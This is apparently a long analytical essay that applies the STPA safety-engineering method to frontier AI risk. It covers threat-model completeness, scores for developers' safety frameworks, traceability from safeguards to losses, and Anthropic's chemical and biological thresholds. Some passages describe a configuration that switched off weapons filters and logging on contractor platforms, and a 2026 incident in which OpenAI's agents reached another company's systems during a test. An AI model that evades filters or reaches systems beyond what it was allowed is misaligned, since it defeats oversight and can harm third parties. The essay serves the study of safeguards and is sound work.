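A filled cell can still be incomplete, because a command may be dangerous in more than one situation. *An STPA Primer* (2013), an early tutorial on the method, gives the example of a valve that closes off the main steam line at a nuclear plant. Closing it is unsafe when nothing is leaking, because the reactor then shuts down needlessly, and also when there is a leak but the plant's other support systems are inadequate. If an analyst wrote down only the first case, there would be no blank cell to show that the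 second was missing.

Thomas developed context tables to deal with this problem. The analyst lists the conditions that determine whether a command is safe, then works through every combination of them. His example is a controller that opens train doors. The three yes-or-no conditions are whether the train is moving, whether an emergency requires evacuation, and whether the train is at a platform. They make eight contexts, and the controller can give the command or not in each, which makes 16 cases. Some conditions make no difference in some contexts, so four rows are enough to cover all the cases.

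| Train | Emergency | At a platform | Contexts | Doors told to open | Doors not told to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Either | Either | 4 | Dangerous | Safe |
| Stopped | Yes | Either | 2 | Safe | Dangerous |
| Stopped | No | Yes | 1 | Safe | Safe |
| Stopped | No | No | 1 | Dangerous | Safe |

Seven of the 16 cases are dangerous, five because the controller opens the doors and two because it does not. Timing adds more, since opening the doors too late in an emergency is also dangerous. An analyst who works through every combination also has to consider awkward cases, such as a fire on a moving train, where opening the doors could injure passengers and keeping them closed could trap them. Thomas marks opening the doors as hazardous and suggests that designers let passengers escape into other cars while the train brakes to a stop.

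Some evidence suggests that this search finds cases experts miss. STPA's developers originally relied on expert review to spot missing table entries. When they later applied Thomas's procedure to the older tables, they "invariably found missing entries". They were reporting on their own method and gave no figures, but the people who had overlooked those cases knew STPA well.

An analyst can write a rule, for example that opening the doors of a moving train is always hazardous, and a program can apply it to every matching row. The program can also flag rows that no rule covers. Thomas reports that analysts have used a few simple rules to fill in tables with hundreds of rows.

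### What a full table can leave out

A context table is complete only for the conditions the analyst has listed. The one above has no column for whether someone is standing in the doorway. If the doors close on a passenger at a platform, failing to reopen them is dangerous, yet the table marks that case as safe. Adding the condition would double the number of cases to 32, but the table would already look complete to an analyst who hadn't thought of it. An analyst can also forget a value that a condition can take, such as doors being partly open. *An STPA Primer* rates omitting an important condition as less likely than misjudging a case in the table.

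The entries also depend on which losses the analyst lists. Keeping the doors closed at a platform counts as safe in this table, but it would count as hazardous if the analyst had listed passenger inconvenience as a loss. If an analyst studying an AI developer didn't list large-scale fraud as a loss, they could likewise label as safe a command that allows it.

A missing controller is harder to notice. Suppose a cloud company also sells access to the developer's model and has five commands of its own, which need another 20 cells. An analyst who forgot the cloud company would fill in all 100 cells and have no sign that the table should have had 120.

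The check also does not cover the causes, which analysts still find largely through skill and imagination. The primer warns that even a checklist of causes may limit what analysts consider.

### What AI developers offer instead

Anthropic made the most direct promise about completeness in the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, quotes. For each capability threshold, Anthropic said it would make a "compelling case" that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, and that none of the threat models it left unevaluated carried substantial risk. This goes further than a promise to consult experts, because a critic could refute it by naming one serious danger that Anthropic had left out.

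Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and the introduction to version 3.4, in force from July 2026, does not repeat the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead commits the company to publishing Risk Reports, which explain how a model's capabilities, the threat models and the safeguards fit together and assess the overall risk. A Risk Report could contain the same case for completeness, so the change alone does not show that Anthropic has given up on the idea. But a general assessment of risk is harder to refute with a single example than a claim of completeness.

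Other developers have promised less. According to Collman and colleagues, OpenAI's 2023 framework covered catastrophic scenarios that the company "could reasonably envision", and Google DeepMind based the thresholds in its February 2025 framework on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Both companies thus acknowledged that their analysis had limits, but those limits depend on what their staff and advisers happened to foresee.

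Developers can look for missing dangers by asking experts, having testers explore a model without a set scenario (open-ended red teaming), and watching for new risks after release. Any of these can prove that the list of threat models is incomplete. A biologist may point out a route to a weapon that the company had overlooked, or a tester may find an ability that no threat model covers. But finding nothing does not show that the list is complete, because the experts may share the company's blind spots and the testers may have looked in the wrong places.

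Monitoring detects dangers from events, so nobody has to imagine them in advance, but the first sign of an unforeseen danger may be the harm itself. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to search continually for unknown categories of catastrophic risk "as they emerge". Collman and colleagues welcome this but object that a company also needs some protection against such risks before it has identified them.

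A developer could learn more by having two teams write threat models separately and comparing the results. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and check how many of a second catch have marks. Suppose the first team lists 20 threat models and the second lists 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the threat models that matter, there would be 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 of them. The two teams have 23 between them, so about two would still be missing.

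The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the teams think independently. People who have read the same frameworks will probably think of the same dangers and miss the same ones, and the large overlap would make the list look more complete than it is. For the same reason, it is not very reassuring that most developers have settled on similar categories of risk.

Some researchers have tried to give threat modelers something closer to STPA's table. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that sorts the aspects of an AI system into capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (roughly, what the system is in a position to do) and the areas of the world it could affect. Analysts go through these aspects and their interactions instead of choosing well-known attacks, and trace paths forward from the system and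 backward from the harm. A reviewer could then ask about any aspect the analysts skipped, but the analysts could still miss a danger that fits none of the categories.

### How developers' frameworks scored

Stelling and five colleagues, all at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks and looked for written commitments to find unknown risks. Risk identification made up a quarter of each company's overall score and had three parts: classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones, and modelling how a risk could lead to harm. The researchers scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and weighted it by how important they judged it to be. One researcher first scored risk identification, and two others reviewed the results.

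The median score for risk identification was 16%. OpenAI scored highest at 32%, followed by Anthropic at 26%, while Cohere, Microsoft and Naver each scored 7%. On risk modelling alone, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, and the rest scored between 4% and 29%. xAI was the only company to publish a risk model in its framework, a five-step account of how someone could design a biological or chemical weapon with AI.

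No company scored above 10% for looking for unknown risks. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none described a process aimed at finding them. Anthropic scored no better. The version of its policy that the researchers assessed still promised a compelling case that it had mapped the main threat models, but the promise didn't include a method for finding them all.

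These scores are hard to attribute to a few careless companies. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 75% for risk governance and 47% for risk identification, but it would find almost no practices to copy for unknown risks.

Most companies also did not explain why they had left out particular categories of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining exclusions. An explained exclusion, like a "does not apply" note in an STPA table, shows the reader that someone considered the danger. Cohere did give a reason for excluding radiological and nuclear risks and AI systems that act autonomously or replicate themselves. It argued that studies of whether these capabilities would arise and cause real harm were methodologically immature. That reason is weak, since poor studies are not evidence that a danger is small, but stating it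 allows readers to disagree.

The scores measure whether a company has committed to a process, not whether the process works. A company could commit to an elaborate search for unknown risks, find none, and still score well.

### How much risk lies outside the list?

Collman and colleagues argue that the frameworks imply more confidence than anyone could justify. They wrote for a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series, but their views are their own. They compare AI development to crossing a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and have some way of avoiding the ones they cannot yet detect. They think the frameworks mostly deal with the mines that developers already know how to detect.

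Their main example comes from Anthropic's 2025 policy, in which Anthropic acknowledged the potential risks of highly persuasive AI models but wrote that it did not yet understand this capability well enough to include it in its commitments. Collman and colleagues call this an obvious counterexample to the promise that no unevaluated threat model carried substantial risk. It refutes the promise only if persuasive AI does carry substantial risk. But Anthropic had promised to make the case that it did not, and saying that it did not yet understand the capability does not make that case. Collman and colleagues cite no published case that would fulfil the promise.

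They also point out that Anthropic promised to show that no single unevaluated threat model was a substantial risk, which leaves open how much risk all of them carry together. Suppose there are 50 such threat models, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each risk looks negligible, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

Another of their objections applies to any threshold that analysts derive from a single route to harm. A model with deep practical knowledge of biology might be able to help someone engineer a pathogen, but so might a model that is exceptionally good at learning new skills, or at planning and delegating. A test of biological knowledge would catch only the first. AI capabilities also tend to rise together, so a model that crosses one listed threshold may well have crossed others that nobody has listed. When a model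 crosses a threshold, its developer could therefore search for new threat models as well as apply the safeguards for the expected threat.

Collman and colleagues want developers to put a number on the risk they have not identified, even if it is a guess. They argue that a 20% chance of disaster has very different practical implications from a 0.2% chance. It is hard to find any basis for the number, and Murray and colleagues left the term for unmodelled routes at zero in their own risk models. Leaving the number out has the same effect on the total as guessing zero, whereas publishing a guess would at least let others criticize the assumption.

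Their review covered frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. At least four of the five companies have since replaced their frameworks, but the problem remains. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop with 22 experts on AI risk modelling. They report that there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-established lists of attack methods. For loss of control, analysts have no comparable past events to draw on.

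They conclude that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk. A lower bound can still help a developer compare safeguards or decide which route to close first, but it is much less useful for deciding that a model is safe, because that decision depends on how large the risk could be. An inability argument in a safety case therefore needs an upper bound, which these methods are least able to provide. Murray and Papadatos, who co-wrote the workshop paper, also worked on SaferAI's scoring of the frameworks, so the two papers are not independent.

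### Is a recorded judgment better than an unrecorded one?

Developers could reply that STPA analysts also rely on judgment. They choose the losses, draw the boundary and decide which controllers to include, and they can fill in the whole table without learning whether they chose well. The published studies of AI differ over whose losses to count, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure.

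Analysts can disagree about the later steps too. Thomas designed context tables partly to make analysts write unsafe control actions more consistently. The search for causes leaves even more to the analyst's judgment, and the primer recommends doing it in small groups. This gives no reason to expect two analysts studying the same system to agree, though it doesn't measure how much they would differ.

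STPA cannot prove that an analysis is complete, but it makes disagreements easier to find. If two analysts differ over whether to open the doors of a burning train while it is moving, a reviewer can go to that row of the STPA table, see what each of them decided, and ask why. But if two teams write threat models and only one includes an attack on the water supply, the reviewer cannot tell from the lists alone whether the other team rejected the attack or never thought of it.

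A record can also mislead, because a hundred filled cells look thorough even if the analyst filled them in hastily. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that time pressure and AI-generated documents can produce safety arguments that look coherent but that nobody properly understands. They propose that the decision-maker write a statement of what they understand, with a list of what they don't and whether each gap matters, so that others can challenge it. They tried the idea on a fictional robotics company and devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but have not yet given the tests to anyone.

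Threat modelers could keep a register like this without adopting STPA. It would list the dangers they considered and rejected, with reasons, and the dangers they could not assess. Anthropic's statement about persuasive AI was such an entry, and Collman and colleagues gave the company credit for it while also using it as evidence against the policy. If Anthropic had said nothing about persuasion, Collman and colleagues would have had to think of the danger themselves and guess whether the company had considered it.

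Publishing everything in such a register might give attackers ideas, so developers have good reason to withhold some of it from the public, but an auditor can still examine it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured sharing general findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. Anthropic similarly plans to redact sensitive details from its Risk Reports and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

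The workshop paper adds that an organisation should not audit a developer it has provided services to. SaferAI was in a similar position when it scored G42's framework, which it had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a reader who suspects favouritism can check each of G42's scores.

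## Can each safeguard be traced back to the outcome it is meant to prevent?

A developer can have good lists of dangers and safeguards without knowing which safeguard deals with which danger. Safety engineers keep track with coded links, like those between the aircraft's braking requirement and the loss of life it helps prevent.

### Numbered links

The invented release board, which approved a version of a model after seeing tests of an earlier checkpoint, gives a short example.

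| Code | Item | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | Many people die in an attack that the model helped with | – |
| H-1 | The model gives substantial weapons help to unauthorised people | L-1 |
| UCA-2 | The board approves a version on the basis of tests of an earlier checkpoint | H-1 |
| LS-2.1 | The test report gives the model's name but not the checkpoint | UCA-2 |
| R-2.1 | Test reports must identify the checkpoint, and the board must compare it with the version awaiting release | LS-2.1 |

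A new board member who wonders why R-2.1 exists can trace it up to the deaths it is meant to prevent. A reviewer can start from those deaths, listed as L-1, and read down to see what the developer does to prevent them. If a loss scenario has no requirement below it, the developer has recorded a danger without addressing it. A requirement with nothing above it is also worth questioning, because either it serves no purpose or someone forgot to record the hazard.

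Real analyses branch much more than this. In Mylius's demonstration, one hazard links to four losses and one unsafe control action links to twelve hazards. His codes include part of the trace. For example, LS7.3.1 is the first loss scenario for the third unsafe control action of command 7.

Leveson and Thomas claim that engineers who use STPA can easily maintain complete traceability from requirements to everything else they produce for the system. This may be harder than they suggest, since someone has to update the links whenever the design changes. A link also shows only that an analyst expected a requirement to deal with a scenario, so engineers still need to test whether it does.

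### What a change reopens

Suppose the developer wants to stop verifying accounts because customers complain about the delay. The links show every scenario that verification was supposed to prevent. Without them, staff would have to reread the whole safety case or find the people who wrote it to identify those scenarios. Filters may also prevent some of them, but for the rest the developer needs a new safeguard or a new argument that H-1 is under control.

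When the model is replaced, every claim that rests on tests of the old version loses its evidence. Claims about how the board makes decisions can stand, because the board has not changed. Claims about the filters may still hold but need to be rechecked, since a filter that worked on the old model's answers may miss the same information when the new model words it differently.

Mylius expects the control structure to make such updates easier because it shows which commands a change affects. He also suggests that accident investigators could start from it when using CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), a sister method of STPA. Both ideas are reasonable, but he analysed a hypothetical deployment and did not test how much effort the links save when a real system changes.

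### Hazard logs

Engineers often keep this information in a hazard log, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a tool for tracking the hazards an organisation must mitigate. The organisation can use a tracking system linked to the log to assign someone the work of reducing each unacceptable risk. An entry for H-1 might list the safeguards, the evidence for each, the person responsible and the date of the last review.

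It might also describe the residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. A risk owner decides whether to accept this risk or spend more on reducing it. In British practice, the owner may stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

Feakins and colleagues sketch how this could work for a model that knows about weapons. The developer has too much training data to remove all the relevant information, so it trains the model on people's ratings of its answers to discourage harmful ones. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before answering. But training on people's ratings can also make a model more sycophantic, and the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that. If the log records both effects, an engineer who later changes the training to reduce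 sycophancy will know that it also helped prevent harmful answers about weapons.

The three authors think AI developers are already well placed to keep such logs, because they publish test results and system cards, the reports that accompany new models and describe their risks and safeguards. But a system card mostly describes a model at its release, while engineers keep a hazard log open for as long as the system is in use.

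### From an STPA to a safety case

Mylius also gives a pattern for turning an STPA into a safety case, drawing on earlier work by Ahlbrecht and colleagues. Each kind of item in the STPA supplies one level of the argument. Applied to the release board, the pattern looks like this:

| Level | What the developer argues | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The system is safe to deploy in a stated context | Customers can safely use this version over the internet |
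| Losses | The developer prevents each unacceptable loss | No attack that the model helped with kills many people (L-1) |
| Hazards | Preventing certain hazards prevents the loss | The model does not give substantial weapons help to unauthorised people (H-1) |
| Control actions | Particular commands prevent the hazard | The board approves only versions that are safe to release |
| Unsafe control actions | Each command could be unsafe in identified ways | The board could rely on tests of an earlier checkpoint (UCA-2) |
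| Loss scenarios | Identified causes could make the command unsafe | The test report could leave out the checkpoint (LS-2.1) |
| Evidence | Safeguards are in place or requirements met | The test report and the release record give the same checkpoint number |

The evidence appears only at the bottom, so every claim above depends on it. If an auditor finds a release record without a checkpoint number, the argument about LS-2.1 fails, and so does each claim on the path from there to the top. The developer can leave the other branches alone while it repairs this one.

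Feakins and colleagues arrange their sample safety case differently. They group the safeguards under each hazardous event by stage (development, deployment and post-deployment). This makes it easier to include decisions from early in training, which an analysis of the release board could miss. They call the result an "auditable trail".

The inability argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched has fewer levels, but it is also traceable within its scope, because a failed evaluation shows which capability limit no longer holds. However, it contains no commands, and a reader cannot use it to find out what happens if someone switches off a filter.

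### Tracing Anthropic's weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A third-party summary, *CB Threat Models*, explains that a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and to deploy them. The threshold is therefore a small threat model that specifies an actor, a kind of help and an outcome. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* describes it as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

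The trace works best for CB-1. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". These protections include classifiers, automated filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A reader can trace the filters back through CB-1 to the person with a science degree and the attack, or start from the attack and trace forward to the filters.

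Test results are harder to place in this chain. As a precaution, a company can treat a model as having a capability without proving that it does, so the decision to apply CB-1 protections need not depend on any single result. For CB-2, Anthropic has to argue that its models fall short. It ran both automated tests and tests involving people on Mythos 5.1 and concluded that the model could not replace the specialists, but that conclusion also required a good deal of judgment. Anthropic had reached the same verdict on Mythos 5 in June 2026, though *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of that system card, describes it as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

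Anthropic also changed the wording of CB-2 in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic considers this a clarification rather than a substantive change. If so, earlier verdicts still stand. But Anthropic's view that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers sounds close to the old wording. To judge whether the change was only a clarification, a reader would need to know which threat model the old wording represented and whether any verdict would have been different under it.

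The most serious break in the chain was a period when some filters were not running. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting also switched off logging, so nobody reviewed the traffic.

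Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

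Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report. In August, it changed its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". When a discovery corrects one part of a traceable argument, the conclusions that depend on that part should be corrected too, as happened here. However, a reader could not have found the problem from the February report.

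The table classifies the links in this chain. "Implied" means the reader has to infer the link, and "absent" means Anthropic itself has reported it missing.

| Link | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to threat model | Stated | CB-1 connects catastrophic damage with people who have basic technical backgrounds |
| Threat model to threshold | Stated | A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help those people |
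| Threshold to test result | Implied | Anthropic weighs several tests and makes a judgment |
| Old CB-2 wording to new | Implied | Anthropic calls the change a clarification, so earlier verdicts presumably stand |
| Threshold to safeguards | Stated | Anthropic treats Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 and gives it Opus 5's protections |
| Safeguards to every place where people use the model | Absent in February 2026 | The Risk Report left out the contractor platforms |
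| Safeguards to evidence that they are running | Absent on those platforms until April 2026 | The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logs |

### When a new model arrives

Anthropic's policy provides for reopening an argument. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic must discuss how a "significantly more capable" model affects the previous Risk Report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company failed to do this on time when it gave the model to its launch partners. The dispute depends partly on what counts as a public release, which the policy does not define. A numbered link from the model to the claims it affects would show which claims had yet to be re-examined, but it would not settle what counts as a public release.

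Anthropic does carry some updates from one document to the next. Its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers readers to the August Risk Report for the reasons behind a changed risk rating. Links to later documents are harder to maintain. Sonnet 5.5's summary points back to Opus 5, but Anthropic published Opus 5's card first, so that card will not show which later models use the same protections unless the company updates it. Someone who found a flaw in Opus 5's filters would need to know which models those are. Anthropic can update a published card, as it did when it corrected the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publication and listed the correction in a changelog.

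### Links that developers withhold

Developers can reply that the public record is deliberately incomplete. Anthropic says it redacts text from a report if publishing it would increase the risk of misuse, or if the text is commercially sensitive and the public benefit does not justify releasing it. The first reason is strong for weapons, because a full trace would show which steps toward a weapon the safeguards cover, and an attacker could use it to find the steps left uncovered. Replacing the steps with code numbers would hide the chemistry, but an attacker who saw a code with no safeguard beside it would still learn that a gap exists.

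An auditor with access could ask whether each withheld step has a safeguard, whether the testers examined the version that customers received, and what evidence shows that the filters run on every platform. Asking for that evidence might have exposed the contractor gap, because there were no logs to provide.

Anthropic already shows some outsiders more than it publishes. For METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D”*, Anthropic shared an internal review of its February Risk Report, some results of its internal monitoring, and details of a staff survey. METR, which evaluates AI models, had also seen five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version. METR's review covered the automation of AI research, so readers cannot use it to judge the weapons argument. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the Risk Reports, but The Next Web reported in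 August that it had not done so.

Redaction can also go further than security requires. Anthropic had its Mythos 5 model review the August report with access to internal documents, and published the review. One criticism was that the company had redacted an entire incident when it could have given a more abstract account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

### Is the gap in the method or in the documents?

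Developers can record the links between safeguards and outcomes when they do threat modeling, and an outsider can already follow some of these links in CB-1. A developer could give every task in a scenario a code, then list which tasks each filter, account check and test covers. It could keep this log private but let an auditor inspect it. Some companies may already do this.

Secrecy does not explain the contractor gap, though, because Anthropic had not noticed the link was missing. As with the release board's mistake, a threat model of the attackers has no way to represent the setting that disabled the filters, the person who could change it, or the signal that should have alerted the safeguards team. In an STPA, switching off the filters would be a command, and the analyst would have to ask when it was unsafe and how anyone would find out.

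A threat modeler could have found the same gap by asking how an attacker might get unfiltered access. Anthropic wrote in August that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a job at a company that employs its contractors. A scenario about such a person would lead the developer to require that the filters also run for contractors, and the developer could trace that requirement back to the deaths it is meant to prevent. But the modeler would have to think of the contractor first, whereas an analyst who had diagrammed the filters and their off switch would already have the command to examine.

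## Does STPA find hazards that other methods miss, and what does it cost?

Engineers have compared STPA with older methods in nuclear power, aviation and defence, and their reported results favour STPA. Most of these accounts come from people who developed or teach STPA, and few include a count of the causes each method found.

### Comparisons on the same system

The most informative comparison is a blind study for EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, which Leveson describes in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*. Several teams analysed the same design for a nuclear plant's safety system. Independent experts used fault trees, event trees, FMEA, HAZOP and other methods, while two students working with Leveson spent two weeks on an STPA. After handing in their results, the teams learned that a plant with this design had already had a very serious event. Only the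 STPA team had found the scenario that occurred.

The experts using the older methods were independent of Leveson, but the STPA team was not. The test also depended on a single scenario. If each of five teams had a 30% chance of finding the scenario whatever method it used, the chance that exactly one team would find it is 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴, or about 36%, and the chance that only the STPA team would is about 7%. The result is encouraging, but it would take many more scenarios to measure how much better STPA is.

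Leveson also compares an STPA of the warning system on the UH-60MU Black Hawk helicopter with a separate analysis that followed standard civil and military procedures. She reports that the STPA analysts found all the causes of hazards identified in the standard analysis, as well as design flaws, unsafe crew behaviour and problems between components. The standard analysis had rated the loss of altitude readings in poor visibility as a marginal hazard, but the STPA analysts described how a crew could wrongly believe they were flying level and hit the ground. Leveson gives no totals for either analysis, and does not say whether the STPA analysts had read the standard analysis beforehand.

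In another of Leveson's cases, analysts using STPA described an accident before it happened. Navy escort vessels had run into each other twice while testing a system that holds a ship in position. The analysts found scenarios that were missing from the existing fault trees and failure analysis, but the people responsible did not act on them. Within two months of entering operation, a vessel ran into a submarine in a way the analysts had described. This is better evidence of foresight than explaining a past accident. But a long enough list of scenarios will include most accidents, and Leveson does not say how many others the analysts had listed.

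She writes that hundreds of comparisons with traditional approaches all show STPA to be better. Such complete agreement is a reason for caution, because analysts who found nothing new would have had little reason to publish. Some successes may stay private too. Officials who evaluated STPA for aviation said companies hesitate to show regulators a new method because it could raise new concerns and delay approval.

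### The evaluation for aviation regulators

Those officials took part in a project that Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) describe in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*. About 20 specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration joined experts from the European and Brazilian aviation regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA. They learned STPA in meetings and workshops, then applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. Afterwards, they compared their findings with problems found in operation, which neither they nor the original analysis teams had known about.

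The participants found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked. They were new to leading STPA projects, so the result suggests that the method can help people other than its inventors. However, no second group spent the same number of hours re-examining the systems with a standard method, and any capable group might have found flaws by taking a fresh look. The choice of systems could also have affected the result, because STPA is better suited to finding flaws in software, or in how pilots use it, than to finding broken parts.

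Much of the remaining evidence is opinion. On each survey question, more than two-thirds of those who responded agreed on the answer, and all the participants thought STPA gave them a stronger way to identify assumptions about people and automation. Most believed it would catch the problems behind the Boeing 737 MAX accidents more reliably than current practice, but they already knew what had gone wrong, and some had missed part of the discussion of those accidents. The evaluation was also not independent, because Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook and Van Houdt was one of the project's two sponsors.

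### Google's experience

Google has used STPA to prevent outages rather than injuries. Mylius cites a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google reported that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is the company's own estimate, and it assumes engineers would have recognised the defects the analysis identified and fixed them in time.

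*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) illustrates STPA with an automatic controller that reduces a service's allocation of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its share. One unsafe control action is to reduce the allocation below what the service needs. Google's engineers had concentrated on making the controller calculate the right reduction, but had paid less attention to the usage figures it received. If those figures were too low, the controller would work as designed and still leave the service with too few resources.

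This happened in 2021, when the controller received incorrect figures for a critical service and planned a large cut. The system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it didn't notify anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not say whether the analysis came before the outage, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a test of it.

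They also report finding hundreds of scenarios in other Google systems before any of them caused an outage. No one analysed the same systems with another method, and the two authors don't say how many of the scenarios would ever have occurred. They give a plausible reason why STPA would add something at Google. Its engineers had mostly learned from past outages, and they work hard to prevent the outages that would teach them more. AI developers have a similar problem because they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from.

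### What the studies of AI show

The early work on AI tested whether analysts could use STPA at all. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems: a statistical model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning system that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the sepsis model, they relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months, and for the image generators she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants.

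Rismani and colleagues concluded that STPA's main steps work for AI but need adapting, because AI systems can be opaque and people disagree about what counts as harm. They think STPA can help analysts find hazards that build up from several small problems and trace a harm to someone who can reduce it. They were studying how to adapt STPA and what it offers analysts, so they did not test whether it finds more hazards than another method. The systems they studied also had much narrower uses than the general-purpose agents developers now deploy.

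Mylius applied STPA to a case closer to frontier developers' concerns, an AI agent deployed inside a company, and found human, organisational and technical causes of possible harm. He compared his results with a published safety case sketch for the same scenario and found causes that the sketch had not made explicit. But the sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius took his hazards from an assumed threat model. His study shows that STPA can add detail to a threat someone has already identified. It does not show that threat modelers would have missed those causes if they had looked for them.

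Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. NASA's *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024) supports this point by describing hazard analysis in general as "guided human enumeration". In both HAZOP and STPA, people go through a representation of a system and ask what could happen. If most of the benefit comes from having to ask about every item, structured threat modeling might provide much of the same benefit.

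None of these studies compares STPA with a developer's own threat modeling on the same system. Mylius proposes a pilot that would come close. One or two people would take a threat model that worries the company, interview staff who know the system, and carry out an STPA. They would track the staff time and compare the results with the hazards that current techniques had identified. For a fair test, the company would also need to give a team of threat modelers the same number of extra hours. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether the new findings came from STPA or from the extra time.

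### Adapting STPA to machine learning

STPA analysts examine a controller's commands one by one, which is difficult if the controller is a neural network. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt the method for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. They demonstrate it on a simulated delivery drone and, because they can't break the network into understandable parts, divide the drone's mission into phases: takeoff and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing.

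They still begin with losses, such as injury to a person, and hazards, such as flying too close to an obstacle. But they find loss scenarios by running experiments rather than by reasoning about a control structure. They add noise to the drone's sensors, delay its responses or increase the wind, and see when the drone becomes unsafe. The developers can then change the training and test the drone again.

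This version can estimate how often a scenario occurs under tested conditions, which ordinary STPA does not do. It also makes STPA more like the model evaluations that AI developers already run. The results depend on which disturbances the analysts think to try, and Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot formally guarantee safety.

Other researchers are using language models to reduce the work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool whose software creates a blank entry for each of the four types of unsafe control action under every command, so that none is missed. The language model must then fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply.

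That content can still be wrong. Tetteh and colleagues list familiar errors, such as citing a safety standard that does not exist or writing a constraint too vague to test. They applied STPA to their own tool to derive rules for using it safely, then asked language models to derive the rules again from the tool's design. Two leading models recovered 18 of the 21 rules for writing an analysis and all eight rules for managing the tool. Two weaker models recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. A developer could get equally full tables from both pairs but learn much less from the weaker pair's.

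Automatic comparisons can easily mislead. An early version of the tool reported that two models disagreed completely, only because they had used different names for the same controllers. Tetteh and colleagues fixed this by comparing meanings, but their main tests measure whether the tool follows its rules, not whether it finds real hazards. Testing that would require a system with flaws the researchers already knew about, using information the models did not have, as in the nuclear comparison.

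### Did the 2026 incidents come from capabilities or controls?

Incidents at AI companies give limited evidence about which causes matter in practice. In the 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reached another company's systems during a test. OpenAI then tightened its monitoring and isolation, which suggests it saw a need for stronger controls, though it also cited Astra's cyber abilities. The controls and the agents' abilities could both matter, because less capable agents might have done no harm under the same controls.

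The gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms is a clearer case of a configuration problem, in a place the company had not considered a source of risk.

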